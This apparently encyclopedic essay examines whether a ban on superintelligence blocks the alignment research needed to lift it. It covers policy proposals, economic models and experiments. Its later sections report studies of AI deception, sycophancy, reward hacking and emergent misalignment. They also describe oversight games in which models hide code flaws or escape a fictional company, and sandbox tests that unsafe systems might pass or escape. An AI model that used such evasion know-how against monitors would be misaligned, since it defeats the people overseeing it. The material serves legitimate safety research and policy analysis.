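# The bootstrapping problem: when a ban on advanced AI blocks the research needed to lift it

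## How can a ban block the research needed to lift it?

The bootstrapping problem is a difficulty for proposals to ban the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most people who propose such a ban want it to last only until developers know how to build these systems safely. But perhaps nobody can learn to do that without building some of them first. If so, the ban stops the research that would justify lifting it and so becomes permanent.

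A ban on advanced AI can block the research needed to lift it if the only way to show that such AI is safe is to build and test it. Similarly, if a town required people to prove on the road that they could drive before it let them drive, it would never license anyone. Towns avoid this problem with learner's permits and instructors. It is less clear whether anything comparable exists for advanced AI, partly because some researchers think a single failed test could leave no chance to try again.

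Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check or correct it. The target system is the kind of highly capable AI that the ban forbids and that alignment methods must eventually work on. In the proposals below, this is superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A permitted system is an AI, usually a weaker one, that people may still train, run or study under the ban. Transfer is the degree to which a safety result found on permitted systems also holds for the target system.

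A relaxation condition is a stated requirement that, once met, loosens or ends the ban. The term comes from Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the narrower "termination condition" for a requirement that ends an agreement permanently. Most proposals leave enforcement to governments. A few rely on a guardian, a hypothetical AI powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban on building rival advanced AI. One example is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny".

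### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever controls the ban lifts it only on evidence that alignment methods work on the target system.
2. That evidence comes only from building the target system or something close to it.
3. The ban forbids building either.

So the evidence never comes, and the ban never ends.

The conclusion follows if people obey the ban and nobody had the evidence before it began. Both assumptions can be disputed. For instance, a secret project might produce evidence, though other governments would have little reason to trust it. The people who draft a ban choose premises 1 and 3, because they decide what would end it and what it covers. They can't settle premise 2, which is a claim about how much scientists can learn without the banned AI.

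Each way out of the problem rejects a premise or accepts the conclusion. Researchers who expect results from permitted systems to transfer to banned ones reject premise 2, because they think the evidence can come from another source. So do those who hope that theory could show a system to be safe before anyone builds it. Drafters can make premise 3 false by changing the ban. They might grant a licensed exemption, which permits a named project to do otherwise banned research under set controls. They might let a guardian host the research in a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers could build and test a system without affecting the outside world. Or they might start the ban only once the target system exists, so that researchers can study it. Premise 1 fails if the ban can end on other grounds, such as a fixed date.

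One can also coherently accept a permanent ban. Finke cites Aguirre as advising that humanity never develop certain levels of AI capability. An agreement based on that view needs no condition for relaxing the ban, because the ban is meant to be permanent.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. The case for it rests on the expectation that the hardest alignment problems will appear late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect far tougher problems to emerge only at levels of capability where humanity could no longer recover from a failure. They add that an AI's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and that nobody can say with certainty how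 a system would act in situations unlike those it trained on.

If they are right, weaker systems cannot supply the evidence, and the experiment that would supply it might cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the same worry, that trial and error may be unavailable because losing control of an AI more powerful than humans would be irreversible. An opponent of bans can therefore object that a ban defeats its own purpose. A supporter can answer that without a ban, the evidence would still be missing when somebody built the system. Both could accept all three premises, so the premises do not settle the disagreement.

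The premises weaken a common defence of a ban, that it buys time. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement presents the ban as time for, among other things, research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is and five years might not be enough. Extra decades help if researchers are short of time or ideas, but much less if they have ideas and nothing to test them on.

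Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a ban, argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it can't last, because research will probably find more efficient ways to make AI, or some rogue actor will get round the ban. They would prefer to use the time before then to augment human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are able enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. In effect they reject premise 2. They think the evidence could come from better reasoning, and they regard the existing field's reliance on trial and error as the bottleneck.

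Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint is hard to design partly because it has to leave room for the alignment research it is supposed to allow time for. He thinks the most extreme policy, an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development, can fail to account for this. He also expects AI systems to do much of the alignment work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A ban that stopped the development of such systems would then deprive the field of some of its labour as well as the systems it studies.

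The ban could be lifted gradually, although the three premises treat lifting it as a single event. Finke imagines a ceiling on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) that governments raise in steps, each with its own condition. Evidence for a small rise might come from systems just below the ceiling, so premise 2 looks much weaker for the next step than for superintelligence. The problem returns if humans could no longer correct a mistake after one of the steps. Anyone deciding whether to take that step would have evidence only from below it, and nobody knows where that step is.

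### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets two conditions for lifting it. Under the statement, governments would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute, a nonprofit, now counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the group Ekō's version of the petition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the early supporters.

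The first condition comes close to premise 1. It concerns superintelligence itself, so a consensus that today's chatbots are safe would not meet it. But it requires agreement among scientists, which they could reach without evidence from the target system, whether through theory, by extrapolating from weaker systems, or for poor reasons. It is also worded in the future tense ("will be done"), so the consensus would be a forecast about a system nobody has yet built. That seems unavoidable in a condition for permission to build something, but the condition doesn't specify what the forecast should be based on.

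Premise 3 is harder to find. The signatories want to prohibit the *development* of superintelligence, but their one-sentence statement leaves unclear whether that includes a slightly less capable system or a small copy built only for testing. That would depend on how governments wrote the rule. The second condition, public buy-in, is not directly related to the bootstrapping problem. Even if alignment researchers satisfied every scientist, the ban would remain if voters disliked the result.

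### The draft agreement from MIRI

In November 2025, MIRI published a fifteen-article draft by Scher and colleagues showing what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, governs the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily monitoring. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

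The draft's main restrictions apply to training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft would ideally limit what a system can do, but it uses compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code, data and planned compute; approved techniques only; written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
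| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from carve-outs |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the agreement's upper limit. The leading models had already exceeded that limit when the authors chose it. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about thirty models had passed 10^25, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. A new model under the agreement would therefore use less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, although better algorithms could make it more capable than older models of its size.

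Compute is only half of the scheme. Article VIII also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run at the 10^24 limit would do what takes about eighty times as much today. The article therefore covers four kinds of work:

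- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the compute it needs;
- ways of spreading training across scattered sites or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers may continue controlled research, but their governments must monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody may do prohibited research, and states may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not fix the boundary between the two classes, and the division can move it.

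Article VIII has the side effect of making the bootstrapping problem harder to solve. Without it, algorithmic progress would bring permitted systems steadily closer to the target system, giving researchers better and better material to study. The drafters want to prevent this because a permitted system that came close enough would be as dangerous as a forbidden one. If the article works, safety results will still have to transfer across a gap about as wide as it was when the ban began.

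The list does not include alignment research as such. The draft also does not stop anyone from running existing models. The notes to Article VII list services such as ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips, and the authors say that openly released models cannot be recalled anyway. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Researchers could still test these models, examine their internal workings, and retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

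Alignment work that changes how a model learns would still face some restrictions. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a researcher with a new way of training a model to be honest would have to get it approved before trying it at that scale. Inspectors also check these runs for unfamiliar methods as signs of restricted research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better may well make it more capable, which would bring the technique under Article VIII; *AI pause will likely backfire* makes the broader claim that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. How much alignment work would suffer depends on decisions that the draft leaves to the technical body.

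### On which systems could researchers build a track record?

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, but leave the details open to debate. One is a strong field of alignment research with a "years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". Another is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The others are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI development project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and similar matters.

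The consensus condition resembles the Statement's and explicitly names the target system. The track record condition is more revealing, because researchers can only build a track record by working on something.

It could be a record of work on existing models and on new ones below 10^24 FLOP. None of these would be superintelligent, and the authors intend the halt to come before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. Even a long, good record would be evidence about superintelligence only as far as the results transfer, and the authors' reasoning suggests that they would not expect them to transfer far. They treat the failure to stop current models from lying to users, or from exploiting loopholes in their tasks, as evidence that alignment is not on course, because they consider these problems much easier than the ones to come. But if the later problems are much harder, success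 on the easy ones would be weak evidence that the field could solve them. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, success can count for more, because a method that keeps reducing deception or loophole-seeking as models grow may be a sign that alignment is relatively easy.

Researchers might also work on larger models, because Article IV lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, and a carve-out may allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. This is a gap in premise 3, but a limited one, since Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". A carve-out could bring researchers nearer to the target system without letting them build it. The phrase "something close to it" in premise 2 leaves open whether that is near enough.

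If the monitored global project must exist before governments lift the restrictions, it could do the forbidden research under supervision and supply the missing part of the record. It would then amount to a licensed exemption. If it starts only after they lift the restrictions, the record has to come from weaker systems. The draft can be read either way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, places such a project inside the moratorium. It suggests that humanity might use the halt to develop advanced AI slowly as a joint scientific enterprise, and it lists as an open research question which conditions would make it safe to exempt one highly secure project. Its test for ending the halt is "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe, and it says that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching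 that confidence.

The draft includes something like premise 1 among its suggested conditions and most of premise 3 in its articles, though it allows exceptions whose scope is unspecified. It comes close to asserting premise 2 when it explains why superintelligence is dangerous. A government that adopted the draft would not be in a strict deadlock, but it could end up in one if the technical body granted few exceptions and the global project never began.

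### Bans that people can amend and bans that they cannot

The four conditions appear in the draft's explanation of the agreement, not in its articles. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and, like the treaties Finke surveyed, sets no criteria for ending it. Legally, then, the ban ends or loosens when the people in charge decide it should. The Executive Council can amend any article by consensus, the technical body can change the compute limits unless a Council member vetoes the change, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

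In a ban of this kind, premise 1 describes a policy, which officials can drop. If the evidence proved impossible to get, they could widen the carve-outs, rewrite the condition or give up on it. These changes would be hard to make because either the United States or China can block them by refusing consent. A state also couldn't simply leave and do the research by itself. It must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. After it leaves, the other states may still act against it, using force as a last resort, if it works towards superintelligence.

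Officials who can amend a ban can also lift it too soon. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. These leaders might stop waiting if no one is producing the evidence needed to lift the ban. If the conditions for lifting a ban can't be met but officials can lift it anyway, the ban may be more likely to end too early than to become permanent.

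A guardian could remove that flexibility. Suppose its designers instruct it to block all rival advanced AI until someone has demonstrated alignment on such a system. It would then block every attempt at the demonstration, and because it does not depend on the consent of governments, no vote or conference could overrule it. A drafting mistake that officials could have corrected would become permanent. The designers could give humans a way to change the instruction, but people who wanted to end the ban for bad reasons could use it too, and the more tightly the designers restricted it, the more the original wording would matter. Barnett and Scher list locking in harmful conditions among the main dangers of advanced AI, and they rate that danger as moderate even for a halt run by governments. Under a guardian, the danger would depend largely on whether the designers had noticed, before switching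 the system on, that their condition could never be met.

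## When does the evidence stop short of what lifting the ban requires?

Before anyone drafted a ban on superintelligence, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to safety rules that demand knowledge people can get only by taking the risk. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he called this "trial without error". Walter Olson's review of the book in Reason, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, describes it as a rule that nobody may innovate until the results can be predicted. Wildavsky thought such a rule would stop nearly everything, because people usually find out what a new thing does by trying it. It would also leave old hazards in place, since nobody would run the trials that might have reduced them.

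Wildavsky preferred trial and error. If many people take small risks, some of them come to harm, but everyone learns where the dangers are before they grow. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted him.

Under premises 1 and 3 of the bootstrapping argument, governments demand evidence about the target system and forbid the trials that would produce it. This is a rule of trial without error, and if premise 2 is also true, Wildavsky's objection to such rules applies in full.

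His remedy is harder to apply, because it requires errors that people can survive. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency*, published in The Public Interest in 1978, a decade before the book, described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People in that situation, he wrote, would need to anticipate the dangers from which they could not recover. He also thought anticipation was difficult because people can imagine disasters without limit. Supporters of a ban see superintelligence as one of these exceptional cases. Even if they are right, Wildavsky's point about knowledge still stands, because people who are not allowed to learn from errors need another way to learn.

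### Why a rational chooser can give up on the better option

Wildavsky blamed excessive caution for the lack of trials, but someone who is no more cautious than the facts warrant can also stop experimenting too soon. Economists study this with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. The player learns about a lever only by pulling it. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes the resulting trade-off between exploration (trying each lever to find the better one) and exploitation (pulling the one that currently looks better).

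In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the idea to a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price. Each price is a lever. He asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth eventually. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) report in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that the answer is, in general, no.

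For example, suppose a shop can charge $10, at which half its customers buy, so it earns $5 per customer. It could also charge $20. The owner thinks it equally likely that 40% of customers would pay that (earning $8 each) or that only 10% would (earning $2). She therefore expects to earn $5 per customer at the higher price too, and trying it would teach her something, so she does. The first three customers refuse. She now puts the chance that $20 is the better price at 23%, and expects to earn only $3.37 per customer by charging it. If she cares enough about this month's takings, she goes back to $10 for good. But if $20 was the better price, there was about a 22% chance that the first three customers would all refuse. In that case she never learns of her mistake, because she could only get the evidence to correct it by charging $20.

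The owner acted rationally. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, Francetich and Kreps (2019) state the general result that when levers give no information about each other and the player discounts future rewards (counts them for less than present ones), the best policy always has some chance of settling on the worse lever. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the field, this result holds only with discounting, and a standard policy for players who do not discount eventually learns everything.

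Keeping a ban on AI is the familiar option, and building the target system is the untried one. Patience usually favors trying the unfamiliar option, because a player who loses at a new slot machine can use what he learned on later pulls. It helps much less here, because a single attempt at superintelligence might be catastrophic and leave no chance to try again. Even a government that cared about the year 3000 as much as about next year could refuse to try, and it might be right to refuse, given what it knew. A permanent ban could therefore prove to be a mistake in hindsight even if everyone had decided reasonably at the time, and its permanence alone would not show that its drafters had designed it badly.

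Short-sighted governments would be another obstacle. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit* (2024) describes people who, one after another, choose between two options for their own benefit and pass on what they learn. If the first option gives a better result than the second is expected to give on average, nobody ever tries the second, no matter how much one attempt would help later choosers. Governments that took turns running a ban could behave the same way, since the one that authorised a test would bear the risk while its successors got most of the benefit of what it learned.

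Levers need not be independent, so pulling one can also provide information about another. In Francetich and Kreps's example, a manager who hires on trial learns from one employee's work about other candidates with similar qualifications. Alignment researchers likewise hope to learn about the target system by studying permitted systems. How much they can learn depends on how similar those systems are to the target.

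More observations do not always bring more knowledge, though. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At a price of 1, both curves predict that half the customers will buy, so a seller who always charges 1 learns nothing about which curve is correct, no matter how much data they collect. Similarly, a method's successes on permitted systems would be no evidence about whether it will fail on the target system if those successes were equally likely either way.

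### When it pays to wait

The usual economic argument for caution assumes that waiting brings knowledge. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible developments that might damage the environment by an uncertain amount, such as building on wilderness. Waiting has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because the developer can still build later. According to the OECD, this value arises from uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

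Suppose a dam would earn 1 in its first decade. After that, it would turn out to be worth either 10 (with probability 0.6) or −10 (with probability 0.4), depending on the value of what it flooded.

- Building now is worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3.
- If the government waits a decade and learns nothing, it must still decide blind. It would build then, for an expected 2, so it does better to build now.
- If biologists will have surveyed the valley by the end of the decade, the government can wait and build only in the good case. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it should wait.

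The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the survey and waiting without it, which is 4.

If nobody can learn the dam's effects without building it, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the case for building now returns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this dependent learning; in independent learning, the information comes from elsewhere. They agree with earlier critics of Arrow and Fisher that dependent learning strengthens the case for *some* development. How much development is justified depends on how the information arises. If a tiny trial dam revealed everything, the government could build one, wait for the answer and expect to gain nearly 6, almost as much as with the free survey.

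Fisher and Hanemann regard whether learning is dependent or independent as an empirical question. Their example of dependent learning is offshore oil, where a company learns what is there by drilling exploratory wells. For environmental costs, they thought independent learning was usually closer to the truth, because biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it. AI alignment seems to involve both. Theory and work on permitted systems can continue under a ban, so waiting is worthwhile while this research still produces useful results. Premise 2 implies that it will stop doing so before it has produced enough to lift the ban.

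Economists have had a version of this dispute about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the advice to delay depends on this kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning". In his own model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm.

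The model in the January 2024 draft of Gans has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* for each unit of use and, if it is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner thinks it harmful with probability μ, and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI if μ is below *b*/*d*. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the AI, full adoption is worthwhile up to

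μ = (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff expression gives a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit rises from 25% to 39%, so even a fairly pessimistic planner should try AI in order to learn. If the planner cannot withdraw AI after adopting it, the limit for full early adoption drops to 15%. Even then, a planner slightly above 25% should still adopt AI at roughly half the full rate.

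This supports trying a dangerous technology to learn about it, but only under assumptions that fit ordinary harms. Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and in his model the damage grows in proportion to use, so a small trial can do only a small amount of damage. But a single copy of an unaligned superintelligence might do all the damage at once. His model also assumes that full adoption is certain to reveal any harm, whereas an unsafe AI might pass a test.

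### A worked example with and without a test

Suppose an alignment method has worked on every permitted system researchers have tried it on. The numbers below illustrate how governments might reason about lifting the ban and are not estimates.

Lifting the ban gains 1 if the method also works on the target system and loses 99 if it does not. Keeping the ban counts as 0. If *p* is the probability that the method works on the target system, lifting the ban is worth

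*p* − 99(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.99. Governments therefore need 99% confidence.

For simplicity, treat transfer as all or nothing. With probability *t* = 0.8, results transfer, and a method that works on permitted systems works on the target system too. Otherwise the results say nothing about the target system, and the method works there with probability *q* = 0.5. If researchers have confidence *s* that the method works on permitted systems, their confidence about the target system is

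*p* = *st* + (1 − *t*)*q*.

When *s* is 0.9, this gives 0.82. When *s* is 0.99, it gives 0.892. Unlimited success on permitted systems would raise *s* to 1, and then

*p* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Suppose lifting the ban gains 1 unit of value if advanced AI is safe and loses 99 if it isn't. At 90% confidence that it is safe, lifting the ban has an expected value of 0.9 − 9.9 = −9, so the ban stays. Further decades of the same research would not raise confidence above 90%, because the remaining doubt is about whether the results transfer to advanced AI.

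Now suppose governments allow one test of the target system in a sandbox. They will lift the ban if the system passes and keep it otherwise. Assume that a safe system always passes and does no harm if it gets out. An unsafe system can cause the loss of 99 in either of two ways. It can escape during the test, a containment failure, with probability *e*. If it stays inside, it can still pass, a false pass, with probability *f*, and governments then lift the ban. The combined probability is *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and the whole plan is worth

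0.9 − 0.1 × 99 × [*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

This is positive only if the part in square brackets is below 0.9/9.9, or about 9.1%.

| Loss if the method fails | *e* | *f* | *e* + (1 − *e*)*f* | Limit | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 9.1% | Yes |
| 99 | 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 9.1% | No |
| 99 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% | No |
| 9,999 | 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 0.09% | No |
| 9,999 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.09% | No |

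When *e* is 2% and *f* is 5%, a pass raises confidence from 90% to about 99.5%, which is enough to lift the ban, and the plan is worth about 0.22. When *f* is 10%, the plan is worth about −0.27. Better containment would not help in this second case, because even with no risk of escape, a pass would raise confidence only to 98.9%. That is just short of what governments need, so the test could not change their decision.

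If the harm from failure is 9,999 times the benefit of success, governments need 99.99% confidence, and the combined risk of an escape and of the test passing an unsafe system must stay below about one in 1,100. A 2% chance of escape is then about twenty times too high, even if the test never passes an unsafe system. Two governments that agree on a laboratory's error rates could still disagree about running the test if one thinks failure would be a hundred times worse than the other does.

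For any loss *L*, the limit is *p* / [(1 − *p*)*L*]. Research on permitted systems can raise this limit, which is a reason to continue it even when it cannot justify lifting the ban. If that research raised *t* from 0.8 to 0.9, *p* would rise to 0.95, and with a loss of 99 the limit would roughly double to 19%. The test with a 10% false-pass rate would then be worth running.

### What the example leaves out

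The example assumes a permanent ban does no harm beyond the missed gain of 1. But a ban might also weaken as covert projects advanced, or push people towards other dangers. Olson's review notes that a country that blocks nuclear power burns more coal and wood instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the harm from delay in his model of when to pause. In this example, lifting the ban without a test would beat keeping it forever only if the ban did more than 9 units of harm. The rejected test with *e* = 2% and *f* = 10% becomes worth running once the harm from a permanent ban exceeds about 0.3.

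Governments could also lift the ban in part. If they are 90% confident that a step is safe, it is worth taking when the possible loss is less than nine times the gain. A small increase in the compute limit might qualify if people could reverse it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar argument for small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Lifting the ban in part works only for harms that grow with the size of the experiment.

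Repeated tests would make false passes rarer. If governments required two passes, and the tests erred independently, an unsafe system with *e* = 2% and *f* = 10% would cause the loss 3.2% of the time instead of 11.8%, well within the first limit. But the errors might not be independent, because a system that recognised the first test and behaved well during it could probably do the same in the second. Repetition also wouldn't reduce the risk of escape, which would still be at least 2%. When the loss is 9,999, no number of tests at that level of containment would be enough.

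Finally, the example fixes *t* at 0.8, but researchers can look for evidence about transfer itself by checking whether methods developed on weaker models keep working on stronger ones, as some experiments on current models do. If such checks raised *t* above 0.98, governments could lift the ban without testing the target system. With a loss of 9,999, the threshold would be 0.9998. However, each check compares one permitted system with another. To count it as evidence about the target system, researchers must assume that the step from the strongest permitted system to the target resembles the steps they have already observed.

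## How much can be learned from systems the ban still permits?

Several groups have begun to test whether alignment methods that work on weaker models keep working on stronger ones. The more reliably these methods carry over, the weaker the case for premise 2, the claim that the evidence needed to lift a ban comes only from building the target system or something close to it.

### What researchers would still have

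A ban that began in late 2026 would leave plenty to study. Under MIRI's draft agreement, researchers could still run and retrain existing models and train small new ones. Private models are harder to study than openly released ones because the companies that own them decide who may examine their internals.

Some alignment research needs very little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways to correct a model's misbehaviour by training it for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. Even at full speed, the chip would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations in that time, less than one five-thousandth of the level at which the draft requires a report. Researchers could therefore repeat most of this work under the ban without asking anyone.

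Scher and colleagues would leave the use of existing models largely alone, but only on the assumption that none of them is dangerous to run. If a model could cause a catastrophe without further training, they say, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would have to control the model's use as well. The same would apply to a model that could do a substantial part of AI development by itself, because it could find more efficient algorithms that would make up for the limits on hardware.

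Controls on how models are used would be more invasive and harder to verify than controls on training. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could block it by slowing the network. But a slower network would not help them distinguish a chatbot answering homework questions from the same chatbot designing a better training algorithm. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a model that can do such research.

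In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability. A year later, Chen and colleagues described agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that read the literature, devised training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. The agents were trying to make other models safer, but similar agents could presumably try to make them more capable. A ban that began in late 2026 might therefore have to restrict the use of the best existing models. Alignment researchers could probably learn most from those models, so a ban would need an exception for their work. That exception becomes more important the longer governments wait to adopt a ban.

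### Which failures appear early?

Researchers can already produce some alignment failures on purpose. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models that had extra training on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

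The three models also seem to go wrong in similar ways. The experimenters took pairs of answers generated by the medical model, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how the extra training had changed each model's preference between them. In nine of the ten pairs kept for validation, the training had shifted each model's preference towards the misaligned answer. Studying this failure in one model can therefore help researchers understand it in another model trained on a different subject. But lifting a ban would require findings that carry over from less capable models to more capable ones.

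Chen and colleagues tested whether training methods developed on smaller models also work on larger ones. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people measure success). For each failure, their agents developed a training method on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers then applied the chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It still reduced the failure in all ten cases, on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

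The researchers had used that benchmark to choose between the leading methods, which could have inflated the results. Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, was a cleaner test because they had not used its scores to select anything. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, at both model sizes. However, when the agents developed a method using only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. A method that does well on a single measure of deception may do little more than improve scores on that measure.

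Researchers can measure all of these failures in small models. Others may be absent from weak models or too faint to notice. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have no benchmark because it was too minor in earlier models to justify one, even though it could become dangerous in later ones. Some failures may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each test takes days too. And testing a weak model can't reveal how it would behave if it could overpower the people overseeing it.

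Some failures fall in between, because weak models attempt them but do so badly. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked models to hide a flaw in a working computer program. More capable models succeeded more often, but only because their altered programs were more likely to run properly. Among the programs that did run, the stronger models' flaws were no better hidden. In this range, the models were mostly becoming better programmers, so the success rate alone would be a misleading measure of how deceptiveness changes with capability.

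### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

If weaker AI systems could reliably supervise stronger ones, researchers could use a permitted system they trusted to check a slightly more capable one, then use that one to check the next. They could work up to the target system this way without having to trust a system that hadn't been checked.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed a small-scale version of the problem, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the question as whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can exceed the weaker model's abilities. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for an AI that surpasses them. The comparison is imperfect because the strong model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about the kind of task it is learning, so the weak model's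 labels may only be drawing out abilities it already has. A superhuman system would not have a comparable supply of examples of superhuman work done well.

Engels and colleagues then measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to stop it. They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every loss. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

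They used these results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability, if the overseer could use the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | What the overseen system tries to do | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer, right or wrong | 51.7% |
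| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, which makes the result for that game look much better than the rest. In the other three games, oversight across this gap failed more than 85% of the time. The estimated success rates are even lower for stronger systems.

The trends within the games are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved overseers more than it improved the systems they oversaw. Attackers gained more only in Backdoor Code. So a capable overseer facing an equally capable opponent might do better than today's models.

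Games are weak evidence about real oversight. The models deceived because the experimenters told them to, and playing the role of an AI that escapes is much easier than actually escaping. The programs in Backdoor Code were also simpler than real ones, and a human could often spot the flaw. But the overseers had few of the advantages that a laboratory would have, such as being able to inspect a model's internals or run it thousands of times.

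Those advantages turn out to matter a great deal when oversight proceeds in steps. In the model that Engels and colleagues use, every step has to succeed. If general ability helps both sides equally, and adds one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability, their formula simplifies to

*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

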